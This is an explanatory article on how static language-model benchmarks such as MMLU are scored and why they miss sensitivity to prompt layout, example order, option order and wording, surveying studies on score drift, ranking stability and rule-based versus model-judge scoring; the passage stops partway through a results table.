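# Why static language benchmarks miss sensitivity to prompt wording, and how to test for it

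## What does a static benchmark score tell us, and what does it leave out?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and it can answer a question by adding one token after another. Developers and researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. In a static benchmark, every model receives the same questions in one fixed form and gets one score, usually the percentage it answers correctly.

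MMLU is a widely used static benchmark, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns about 25%.

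MMLU scores soon appeared outside research papers. According to The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024), Google's chief executive cited a score of 90.0% when announcing the Gemini model in December 2023. Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated expert-level accuracy at about 89.8%, partly by educated guess, because exam results did not exist for every subject. Whether comparing the two figures shows that the model knows what experts know depends on how a benchmark run produces its score.

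### How a benchmark run works

One item (a question with its reference answer) from MMLU's high school mathematics section reads, "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?" The options are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. The reference answer is B, since 100 − 25 + 1 = 76. Someone who subtracts but forgets to add one would get 75, which is option A.

A harness, the software that builds the prompts, runs the model and scores its output, inserts this item into a prompt template. The MMLU prompt opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions about high school mathematics. Up to five solved questions from the same subject follow, each with its correct letter. These few-shot examples show the model what kind of reply to give. Hendrycks and colleagues fixed one set of five per subject so that every model sees the same ones. The prompt ends with the item itself and the word "Answer:".

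The model has now assigned a probability to every token that might follow "Answer:", and the harness can turn those probabilities into a score in two different ways.

One way to score a multiple-choice benchmark is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options. The original MMLU code takes whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D is most probable as the model's answer, without having the model write anything. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives the example of a model whose most probable next token is an irrelevant word such as "Zygote". The model would still earn the point as long as the correct letter outranked the other three.

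Some harnesses compare the full text of the options instead of their letters. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the calculation. For a prompt x and an option y made up of tokens y1, y2, ..., ym, the harness adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities, each conditional on everything before it:

log P(y | x) = log p(y1 | x) + log p(y2 | x, y1) + ... + log p(ym | x, y1, ..., ym−1)

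The option with the highest total log-probability is chosen. This favors short options, because every extra token adds another negative number to the total. In an invented example, one option has two tokens with probability 0.5 each, and another has six tokens with probability 0.7 each. The products are 0.25 and about 0.12, so the short option is chosen. Dividing each total by the number of tokens chooses the long option instead. Other harnesses divide by the length in bytes, or subtract the log-probability that the option would have without the question. All of these methods are defensible, and they can give different answers to the same item from the same model.

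The other way is to let the model write a reply and then search the text for a letter. This also requires a rule for choosing each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, which can be adjusted with a setting called the temperature, T. Each probability is in effect raised to the power 1/T, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. If the model gives B a probability of 0.6, A 0.3, and C and D 0.05 each, greedy decoding yields B on every run. Sampling yields B on average six times in ten at temperature 1, and about eight times in ten at temperature 0.5. So with sampling, the same prompt can be marked right on one run and wrong on the next. Biderman and colleagues warn that on HumanEval, a benchmark of only 164 programming problems, resampling at the same temperature can erase the small gains that developers advertise.

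Then the harness needs a rule for finding the answer in the text. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023) describes about the simplest possible rule for MMLU, which takes the first character of the reply as the answer. A reply that began "The answer is B" would fail under that rule. Stanford's HELM harness also expects the model to generate the letter, according to Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), so "Zygote" would be marked wrong. Evaluators often have to score generated text because many companies that sell access to their models do not disclose the token probabilities. For open-ended questions, where a correct answer can take many forms, some evaluators use a second language model, called a model judge, to mark the replies.

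The choice of scoring method can greatly affect a model's score. In 2023, users of a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA model scored far lower there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face ran three implementations of MMLU on the same models. LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% with the original code, which compares answer letters, and 63.7% with HELM, which uses generated text. It scored 48.8% with EleutherAI's harness, which the leaderboard used and which then compared the full text of the options. The full-text method did not always give lower scores, since GPT-NeoX-20B, a weaker model, scored highest with it. The templates also differed slightly (one lacked the line naming the subject, for example), so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of scoring. EleutherAI's harness has since changed to match the original code.

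After scoring, the last step is to average the results by dividing the number of right answers by the number of items. Evaluators still have to choose what to average over. Biderman and colleagues note that averaging over all MMLU questions and averaging over the 57 subject scores give results several percentage points apart.

The basic procedure is still in use. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) describes evaluations in which the harness computes the log-probability of every option for multiple-choice tasks and uses greedy decoding or sampling for tasks with written answers. The harness draws the few-shot examples with a fixed seed so that all models get the same ones.

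A score from such a run is the share of these items that the model got right with this template and scoring rule, and it can be used to compare models that went through the same procedure. A model that scores 44% on several thousand four-option questions is clearly not guessing, though some of the questions may have been in its training data. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (Kaddour, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes how this inflates scores. The score doesn't include results for the same items in any other form.

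A benchmark score's error bars don't show how much the score depends on prompt wording. The test harness that Biderman and colleagues maintain reports a standard error by default, which they explain measures how much the score would vary with a different draw of questions from the same pool. They give Mistral-7B's accuracy on MMLU as 48.3% ± 0.8 in one common prompt style and 58.6% ± 0.8 in another. Someone who saw only the first score would have no reason to suspect that a different prompt style would raise it by about 10 points.

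### Four items in four wordings

An invented example shows what a static score leaves out. One model answers four items, each in four wordings with the same correct answer. For instance, the item about the list of numbers could also be worded "How many whole numbers are there from 25 to 100, counting both ends?" In the table, 1 means a right answer and 0 means a wrong one, and the letters name items, not answer options.

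| Item | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Accuracy** | **75%** | **50%** | **50%** | **50%** |

A static benchmark yields only one of these columns. For the same model and the same four questions, an evaluator who picked wording 1 would publish 75%, while one who picked any other wording would publish 50%. The spread is the difference between the best and worst accuracy over a set of prompts, here 25 percentage points. It is one measure of prompt sensitivity, the degree to which a model's answers or scores change when the prompt changes but the correct answer does not.

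The spread misses some of that change. Accuracy stays at 50% between wordings 2 and 3, even though the model now gets B wrong and C right, which changes the marks on half of the items. Accuracy is an average, so changes in opposite directions cancel. An evaluator who compared only the totals for these two wordings would report that the model was perfectly stable.

The model also contradicts itself on item B. It answers correctly in wording 2 and incorrectly in wording 3, as if it had counted 76 numbers in the list and later 75. No single column can show such a contradiction, because each column holds only one answer per item. Adding ten thousand more questions would make the score more precise but would not change this.

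The four zeros for item D don't show whether the model was consistent, meaning that it gave the same answer, right or wrong, to the same question across wordings or repeated runs. It may have chosen 75 every time, which would be a stable error, or it may have chosen 75, 22, 23 and 75, which looks more like guessing. A model that guessed blindly and independently among four options would get four zeros about 32% of the time (0.75 to the fourth power). To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to keep the answers as well as the marks.

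Which facts the model gets wrong also depends on the wording. It gets C and D wrong with wording 2, and B and D wrong with wording 3. D is the only fact it gets wrong every time. A developer who used wording 2 to decide what to fix would work on C and never look at B, and a user who relied on the model for B would get no warning.

Part of this loss comes from averaging and is easy to repair with results by subject or, better, by item. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU overall, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that it scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26%, barely above chance, on college chemistry. Sensitivity to wording and self-contradiction are harder to recover. Even publishing the result for every item would not reveal them, because the evaluator never collected answers to other wordings of the questions.

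### Where the criticism came from

Before today's chatbots existed, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) argued in *Beyond Accuracy* that accuracy on held-out data (examples kept out of training) often overestimates how well a model will work in practice, because those examples tend to share the training data's biases. They added that a single aggregate number makes it hard to find where a model fails and how to fix it.

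Their remedy came from software engineering. In behavioural testing, also known as black-box testing, the tester ignores how a program works inside and checks what it outputs for chosen inputs, one capability at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues turned this into a method for language software, CheckList. It is a grid with capabilities such as vocabulary, negation, logic and robustness to typos as its rows, and three types of test as its columns:

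- A minimum functionality test uses many simple cases with known answers, often generated from a template. Google's commercial service for sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive, negative or neutral, failed 76.4% of a set of simple negations along the lines of "I didn't love the food."
- An invariance test changes the input in a way that should leave the output alone. Swapping place names in tweets to airlines changed the same service's verdict in 20.8% of cases.
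- A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. After the testers added a negative phrase such as "You are lame." to a tweet, the sentiment score went up in 34.6% of cases.

An invariance test compares the model's outputs along each row of the four-item table. It requires no reference answers, so it also works on unlabelled text. For the same reason, it cannot detect a consistent error, and Item D would pass if the model gave the same wrong answer four times.

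In one benchmark task, a model decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, were right about 91% of the time, above human accuracy on the benchmark. Swapping two neighbouring letters in a question changed 18.2% of BERT's answers and 12.0% of RoBERTa's. Reversing the order of the two questions changed 4.4% and 2.2%. These changes were rarer, but each is a self-contradiction, because whether two questions mean the same thing doesn't depend on their order.

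These failure rates do not estimate how often a model errs in ordinary use, because the testers aimed at suspected weak points. BERT and RoBERTa correctly classified 91.5% and 93.9% of real film-review sentences containing a negation, although they failed many of the templated negation tests. Some of those tests expected the label "neutral", which was absent from the models' training data. The models were also small classifiers with a handful of possible outputs, unlike current chatbots. The testing method remains more useful than the rates themselves. In a trial with 18 practitioners who each had two hours to test a model, those given CheckList's capabilities and templates found 6.2 bugs worth fixing on average, against 2.2 for those without. Ribeiro and colleagues offered CheckList as a complement to benchmarks.

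In *Inadequacies of Large Language Model Benchmarks in the Era of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, McIntosh, Susnjak and colleagues (2024) reviewed 23 benchmarks, including MMLU and HELM, selected from literature published up to October 2023. They grouped possible shortcomings into people, process and technology, a scheme from cybersecurity, and judged whether each benchmark had each shortcoming and whether its makers had acknowledged or resolved it. They judged 22 of the 23 to be open to response variability, which includes shifts in accuracy after trivial format changes. They found inconsistent implementation across research teams in 18 benchmarks and problems with prompt design in 14. They also observed that many benchmarks score only a model's first attempt and never check whether its answers stay consistent over several interactions.

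The reviewers acknowledge that the counts are their own judgements, and these are not always consistent. Their text includes HaluEval, a test for fabricated statements, among the 22, but their summary table marks its response variability as resolved or not present. They also reran none of the benchmarks, so the review shows how common the weakness is in benchmark design but does not estimate its size. Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) were also critical in *Measuring what matters*, a later and much larger review of 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences, which concluded that very few offer a rigorous evaluation.

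McIntosh and colleagues would keep static benchmarks as a first filter, much as an employer uses an aptitude test. They would then add behavioural profiling, to examine how a model adapts and reasons in realistic scenarios, and regular audits once the model is in use. They leave the question of how to do the profiling to future research.

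## How far do scores and rankings move when only the wording or layout changes?

A model's answer should not depend on a prompt's layout, the order of its solved examples, the order of its answer options or its exact wording. Between 2021 and 2024, researchers mostly studied the first three, on models that developers have since replaced. Three large studies of wording followed in 2025 and 2026. Changing any of the four can move scores, but the changes differ in whether they affect all models alike, which largely determines whether rankings stay the same.

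### Layout

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) examines labels, punctuation, capitals and spacing. In one task, the model reads a short passage and names which of four kinds of stereotype it concerns. Accuracy was 4.3% with the labels "passage:" and "answer:", and 82.6% without the two colons. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

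They built a tool called FormatSpread to find such cases systematically. It starts with a grammar, which is a set of rules for generating layouts. A layout consists of fields. Each field has a descriptor (a label such as "Passage"), a separator (such as a colon and a space) and a slot for the text. A joining string, such as a line break or a pair of vertical bars, connects the fields. For lists of options, the grammar also covers the numbering style and its brackets, so "(A)" can become "[A]" or "I."

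Two layouts count as equivalent if they have the same fields in the same arrangement, with the same descriptors, and differ only in capitalization, separators, spacing or numbering. So "Passage: … || Answer: …" is equivalent to the same two descriptors in capitals on separate lines, but not to "Text: … || Reply: …", which changes the descriptors. Further rules exclude unnatural layouts, such as one with a line break after each descriptor but none between the fields.

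Testing every layout on every item is expensive, since 320 layouts and 2,500 items require 800,000 runs. Improving a layout step by step doesn't work. When Sclar and colleagues made two small changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, which is what chance would produce.

FormatSpread instead uses the results so far to choose which layout to test next. For each layout, it keeps a probability distribution over the true accuracy, based on the right and wrong answers so far. In each round, it draws one random value from every distribution, runs the layout with the highest draw on a small batch of new items, and updates that layout's distribution. Layouts that keep failing soon get few runs, while those with little data can still be picked. Half of the budget goes to finding the best layout this way, and the other half to finding the worst by picking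 the lowest draw. In the example with 800,000 possible runs, this method estimates the spread to within 2 points using 5% of them.

With only ten random layouts on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. With 320 layouts, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. LLaMA-2-70B had a median of 17.1 and a maximum of 88, but the two models were scored differently, so their results are not strictly comparable. The maxima come from single tasks, so the medians are a better guide to what an evaluator should expect. Even the medians are larger than many of the gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

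Layout also affected which model won. Sclar and colleagues measured how often a model that led by at least 2 points under one layout trailed by at least 2 points under another. For LLaMA-2-13B and the larger LLaMA-2-70B, this happened 14% of the time. In about three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. A layout that worked well for one model often worked poorly for another.

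### The order of the solved examples

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested whether the order of the examples in a few-shot prompt matters. Each prompt contained four labelled snippets from film reviews, such as "Review: the greatest musicians. Sentiment: positive" and "Review: redundant concept. Sentiment: negative", followed by a new review for the model to label. The researchers ran all 24 possible orders of the four examples on OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models.

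Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy, close to a model trained on the full dataset, while others gave about 50%, which is chance level. With most of the failing prompts, the model gave nearly every input the same label. Larger models were less sensitive to order on some tasks. For the largest GPT-3 model, the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.6 points on these film reviews, but it was 7.3 points on the task of separating subjective from objective sentences.

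Good orders did not carry over between models either. One order gave 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next size down. Across all 24 orders, the rank correlation between the results of two GPT-3 models was 0.05, where 1 means both models rank the orders identically and 0 means no relation. A benchmark that uses the same order for every model, as MMLU does with its five examples per subject, may therefore favour some models. *Order Matters* (2025) still described universally good orders as hard to identify.

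### The order of the answer options

In the MMLU item about the numbers from 25 to 100, the correct answer, 76, is option B, but it could just as well be A or D. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved the correct answer to the same position in every MMLU question and reran the whole benchmark with no solved examples in the prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the 20 models they tested.

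| Model | Original order | All correct answers at A | At B | At C | At D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

LLaMA-30B scored 27 points higher when every correct answer was at A than when every correct answer was at D. With the correct answers at A, it beat GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had led by 14 points in the original order. The score changes because the model picks some options more often than others. For example, a model that can answer half of the questions and picks A on the rest will score 100% if every correct answer is at A and 50% if none is. On 1,000 questions with correct answers split evenly among the letters, LLaMA-30B picked A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%.

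This design exaggerates how much a model's preference for certain answer positions affects an ordinary benchmark score. The four rearranged scores average 53.4% for LLaMA-30B and 67.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, almost exactly what each model scored originally. MMLU spreads its correct answers over all four letters, so gains on some questions offset losses on others. The preference therefore doesn't change the overall score much and can't be seen in it, but the position of the correct answer can still determine whether the model gets a particular question right.

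The preference could have two causes. One is position bias, where the model favours an option because of its place in the list, such as first or last. The other is what Zheng and colleagues call token bias, where the model gives an option letter such as "A" a higher probability whatever text follows it. In a normal prompt the first option is always A, so the two biases look the same.

Zheng and colleagues ran two experiments to separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position. They computed accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, and used the standard deviation of these four numbers as a measure of bias. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters, so that they might appear as B, D, A, C from top to bottom, reduced it only to 5.1. Removing the letters and having the model write out the option it chose reduced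 it to 1.0. The letter therefore mattered much more than the position for this model. For others, including LLaMA-30B, a clear bias remained without letters. Removing the letters also changes how the harness reads the answer, so the experiment does not vary the letters alone.

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, were less sure of the cause. They replaced the option letters with rare symbols that have no natural order, then shuffled either the symbols or the option texts. Either way, the bias of the 11 models they tested changed unpredictably, and they concluded that neither kind of bias is easy to remove. They also cite Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), who found that particular option orders moved GPT-4's results on MMLU subjects by as much as 30% in either direction.

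### Measuring whether a ranking has changed

Alzahrani and colleagues focused mainly on leaderboards. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. It is the number of model pairs that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs.

Suppose four models score 80, 70, 60 and 50 on the original test, and 72, 56, 58 and 45 after a change to the prompts. Of the six pairs of models, five kept their order and one, the second and third models, swapped, so Kendall's τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. τ is 1 if no pair swaps and −1 if the whole ranking reverses. All four scores fell, but only the swap affected τ, so τ can be high even when every model's accuracy drops a lot.

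The 11 models form 55 pairs. When the researchers moved every correct answer on MMLU to D, four pairs swapped and τ was (51 − 4) / 55 = 0.85. With every correct answer at A, 15 pairs swapped and τ was 0.45. Llama-2-7B, the weakest model in the original test with 41.8%, came first with 66.4%. (Alzahrani and colleagues describe their figures as rescaled to run from 0 to 1, but their published accuracies reproduce them as plain τ.)

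Milder changes also reordered the list. When the researchers replaced the option letters with the symbols $, &, # and @, τ was 0.69. When they shuffled the options at random in three subjects, after editing out answers such as "all of the above", τ fell to 0.56 and Yi-6B dropped from third place to ninth. These three subjects have only about 300 questions in total, so chance probably contributed to the reshuffling in the middle of the table, where scores were close. Removing the subject name from the instructions, or writing "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", had little effect on the ranking, and τ stayed above 0.9.

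### Wording

In an early study of wording, *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) wrote 550 prompts by hand, such as "Do you find this movie review positive?", and varied mood, tense, voice, modal verbs and synonyms one at a time. With Meta's OPT-30B, prompts with "may" averaged 82.3% accuracy on one set of film reviews, while prompts with "might" averaged 66.0%. Replacing "review" with "commentary" reduced accuracy from 80.8% to 64.3% on that set but raised it by 3 points on a second set of film reviews. Neither shorter prompts nor more common words reliably improved accuracy.

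Newer studies use language models to reword the questions themselves on a large scale. For *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions, without changing the answer options or their order. The questions came from six benchmarks, including MMLU, the science test ARC-Challenge and the reading test RACE. Then 34 models answered the original and all five paraphrases of each question. The study took the most probable option number as each model's answer, which excludes random variation from sampling.

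On average, a model gave the same answer to all six versions of 70% to 85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Most models also scored higher on the original questions than on the paraphrases. The researchers compared the original scores with scores from 1,000 simulated tests, each using one of the six versions of every question, chosen at random. On MMLU, the original score was above the typical range of the simulated scores for 28 models, within it for five and below it for one.

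These counts show the direction of the change better than its size. An average over thousands of questions barely varies between simulated tests, so even a small drop puts the original score outside their range. Average accuracy over all models was 0.54 on both the first and the fifth paraphrase. On the original questions, it was about 0.59 if each benchmark counts equally and about 0.55 if each question counts equally. The typical drop is therefore roughly one to five points.

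Part of the drop may come from poor paraphrases, since nobody checked them by hand. Models gave more distinct answers as paraphrases were added, which Lunardi and colleagues take as a sign of quality, but adding a paraphrase can never lower that number, and one that changed the question would raise it too. GPT-4o mini was also instructed to complete any sentence fragments. This is a problem for HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, where the task is to choose the best ending for an unfinished text.

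Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested changes in vocabulary separately from changes in sentence structure. They ran 23 models, ranging from 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters, on MMLU, on 1,000 questions from SQuAD (where the model must find the answer in a Wikipedia passage) and on AMEGA (where it writes free-form answers about clinical cases and a model judge marks them against medical guidelines). To change the vocabulary, a Llama model replaced words with synonyms. To change the structure, a grammar parser identified which transformations a sentence allowed, such as turning active into passive, and the Llama model carried one out.

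One MMLU item asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the correct answer is "Hierarchy of needs". The structural version starts with the idea, ends with "was proposed by Abraham Maslow", and leaves the options unchanged. The synonym version changes "motives" to "motivations" and also rewords the options, so the correct answer becomes "Ladder of necessities".

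Kostić and colleagues found that replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by 7.7 points on average, while changing sentence structure lowered it by 1.6. On SQuAD, using a score that gives credit for partly matching answers, the drops were 3.4 points for synonyms and 2.7 for structure. On AMEGA, models lost 1.3 points out of 50 with synonyms and 0.5 with structural changes. The researchers conclude that models depend more on surface vocabulary than on grammar.

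In the Maslow item, the Llama model replaced "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of a theory, with "Ladder of necessities", despite instructions to keep specialist terms. Someone who had learned the theory might hesitate over the new name. If such replacements were common, some of the 7.7 points reflect harder questions. That would also help explain why synonyms lowered scores more on MMLU than on SQuAD, where the rules prohibited any change to the answer text.

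### Drift in two directions

An average drop combines answers that became wrong with answers that became right. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, counted the two separately and called both drift. A question shows negative drift if the model answers the original correctly and at least one rewording incorrectly. It shows positive drift if the model fails on the original and succeeds on at least one rewording. Both rates are shares of all questions, which gives two further figures:

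best = reported accuracy + positive drift

worst = reported accuracy − negative drift

A question counts towards "worst" only if the model gets every version right, and towards "best" if it gets any version right. In the earlier table of four items in four wordings, the reported accuracy is 75% if wording 1 is the original. The model gets items B and C wrong in at least one other wording each, so negative drift is 50% and worst-case accuracy is 25%. That is lower than the score for any single wording, all of which were at least 50%, because the worst case combines the worst version of each question. A real test would almost never put all of those versions together.

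Thakur and colleagues tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 500 questions each from MMLU and two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH-Hard. A language model generated an average of about 20 rewordings per question, including polite phrasings, settings such as an artist's studio, passive sentences, substituted names and extra line spacing. A second model discarded rewordings that changed the correct answer, and a third graded the replies.

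Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K questions, 38.2% in the worst case and 99.2% in the best. Mistral-7B scored 9.0% on MATH-Hard, 0% in the worst case and 46.6% in the best. The gap between worst and best cases averaged 74.7 points across all models and benchmarks.

With 20 versions of each question, gaps of this size can arise from modest error rates. If a model had an independent 5% chance of failing each version, it would score 95% on any one set of wordings but answer all 20 versions correctly for only 36% of questions (0.95²⁰). Similarly, if 3% of the rewordings that passed the checking model were faulty, 46% of questions would include at least one faulty rewording. Thakur and colleagues did not compare their checking model with human judgement. When they used other models to write, check and mark the rewordings, average negative drift fell from 45.9% to as little as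 34.0%, though the order of the models from most to least fragile hardly changed.

Their own illustration, a GSM8K problem about the total thickness of four books, shows why the check matters. One rewording breaks the problem into a series of smaller questions, and Phi-4 replies that there is not enough information. The paper prints a shortened version of that rewording, which contains none of the thicknesses. If the full version also lacked them, Phi-4's reply was correct.

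Results for single kinds of rewording are easier to interpret because they aren't the worst of 20. Breaking a problem into smaller questions made 48.9% of correct answers wrong, compared with 27.9% for retelling it in a narrative style and 11.7% for adding whitespace. The whitespace result suggests that a fair share of the drift has little to do with language and would follow almost any change to the input.

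Thakur and colleagues also argue that the best models depend most on the wording, because strong models lose far more answers than they gain. Much of that imbalance arises because a model that gets 95% of the questions right can lose up to 95 points but gain at most 5. On GSM8K, the stronger model, Phi-4, was more stable than Mistral-7B when losses were measured as a share of the answers each first got right. Some rewording broke 59% of Phi-4's correct answers and 94% of Mistral-7B's.

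### Do rankings survive?

Alzahrani and colleagues found that small changes reorder a leaderboard. According to Kostić and colleagues, Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) found that paraphrasing the instructions does too. Lunardi and colleagues found rankings fairly stable and concluded that the problem is the absolute scores, which overstate what models can do. In the table, the results with 11 models come from Alzahrani and colleagues, those with 34 from Lunardi and colleagues, and those with 23 from Kostić and colleagues.

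| Change | Models | Test | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer always at A | 11 | MMLU | 0.45 |
| Options shuffled | 11 | Three MMLU subjects | 0.56 |
| Letters replaced with $, &, #, @ | 11 | MMLU | 0.69 |
| Subject name removed, or "Correct Answer:" | 11 | MMLU | above 0.9 |
| Questions paraphrased | 34 | Six benchmarks, separately | above 0.9 |
| Synonyms | 23 | MMLU / SQuAD / AMEGA | 0.98 / 0.93 / 0.89 |
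| Sentence structure | 23 | MMLU / SQuAD / AMEGA | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.87 |

Two models swap places only if a change lowers one model's score more than the other's and this difference exceeds the original gap between their scores. A ranking can therefore be stable because the models' scores are far apart or because the change affects them all equally.

The choice of models explains part of the disagreement. Lunardi and colleagues compared models with average accuracies from 24% to 87%, and a paraphrase is unlikely to close a gap that wide. But 34 models form 561 pairs, so even with a τ of 0.9, about 28 pairs can swap order. That is enough to reorder the top five models, which were about one point apart. A τ computed over all 34 models is therefore little help in choosing between two of the leading ones.

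Closeness in score also explains much of the movement on SQuAD. GPT-4.1 Nano fell from 8th place to 12th after the synonym changes. These ranks match the scores for how similar an answer is in meaning to the reference. On that measure, the models from 8th to 12th place had started within 0.4 points of one another. GPT-4.1 Nano lost 2.1 points, while the four models below it lost between 1.5 and 1.7. On AMEGA, which had only 135 questions, 15 of the 23 models scored between 34 and 40 out of 50. Kostić and colleagues attribute the weaker agreement on these two benchmarks to task complexity, but close scores and smaller tests could also produce it.

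Close scores don't fully explain why rankings change. The top 11 models in the same study were also within 10 points of one another on MMLU, but replacing words with synonyms lowered each model's score by 8.3 to 9.7 points, and only one of the 55 pairs clearly swapped order. Alzahrani and colleagues tested 11 models whose scores on the same benchmark spanned 32 points, yet 15 pairs swapped order when all correct answers were moved to A. That change raised one model's score by 25 points and lowered another's by 19.

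The kind of change also matters, because a difficulty that all models share lowers every score without changing the ranking, while one specific to each model reorders it. Models seem to share many of their difficulties with wording. For each model, Thakur and colleagues ranked kinds of rewording by how many correct answers each one made wrong, and the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.77. For the order of examples, Lu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 between two models. Models also differ in which option letter they prefer and which layout works best.

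How far scores and rankings move probably also depends on how many questions receive the same change. Lunardi and colleagues gave each question its own paraphrases and ranked the models by the median of 1,000 random mixtures, so a phrase that hurt one model on one question had little effect on that model's total. A new layout or set of option symbols applies to every question, so its effects can add up, although they don't always, as the harmless switch to "Correct Answer:" shows.

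No study in this group tried all of these changes on the same models, so the age of the models remains a possible explanation. The strongest reordering was in models released up to 2023, and newer ones may have weaker preferences for particular letters. The newer studies tested smaller commercial models, such as GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not the flagship versions.

Whether benchmarks overstate ability is harder to settle than whether rewording changes rankings. Models would score lower on reworded questions if they had memorised the original text during training. Lunardi and colleagues suspect this, and found that more models lost accuracy on older benchmarks, but with only six benchmarks the trend was not statistically significant. Scores would also fall, in much the same way for all models, if rewording made the questions awkward or changed their meaning, so lower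 scores with a stable ranking fit both explanations.

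## Is the variation in the model or in the way it is tested?

Many of the studies that found large swings used rule-based scoring, which marks answers by probabilities, text patterns or exact matching, without interpreting their meaning. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that this scoring produces much of the prompt sensitivity attributed to models. A new prompt often changes the form of a model's reply, and a rigid rule can then mark a correct answer wrong.

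NarrativeQA, a benchmark of questions about novels and film scripts, shows how this happens. Its usual score measures how many words a reply shares with the reference answer. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", only one of the two words matches, so the reply gets half credit. A prompt that leads the model to spell out numbers would lower the score without changing what any answer means.

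Multiple-choice scoring has a similar weakness. One prompt template in the study has the instruction to reply "I have chosen option", followed by the choice. A model that follows it will start with "I". If the harness compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D at that point, it is ranking four tokens that the model was unlikely to write there. That ranking may have little to do with the letter the model would have written a few words later.

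### Scoring the same models in two ways

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. Four of the models were open, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral), and three were commercial (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice science tests: ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and the graduate-level GPQA Diamond. The other three require written answers: NarrativeQA, MATH (competition problems) and SimpleQA (questions with short factual answers).

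GPT-4o wrote the templates by paraphrasing the original prompts. The multiple-choice templates differ in their instructions, option labels (letters or numbers) and requested reply format. The questions stay the same. The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling did not contribute to the differences.

The researchers then compared rule-based scores with those from a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge received the question, the reference answer and the tested model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the reference. They told it to ignore any explanation and not to answer the question itself.

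On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's rule-based accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When the judge scored its answers, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Random guessing would score about 25%, so with at least one template, rule-based scoring put the model at chance level even though the judge marked most of its answers correct.

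The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judge's scores, which is too large for that standard deviation. Twelve values with a standard deviation of 0.005 can differ by at most about 0.024 (0.005 × √24). The paper's tables support the smaller variation, giving 0.0046 for this judge and 0.0048 for a second one.

To compare rankings, Hua and colleagues used Spearman's ρ, a rank correlation based on how many places each model moves. For K models, with d the change in a model's rank between two templates,

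ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

If two adjacent models in a ranking of four swap places, each moves by one rank and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The table shows the average ρ over all 66 pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Models scored by rule | Rule-based scoring | Model judge, same models | Model judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Four open | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
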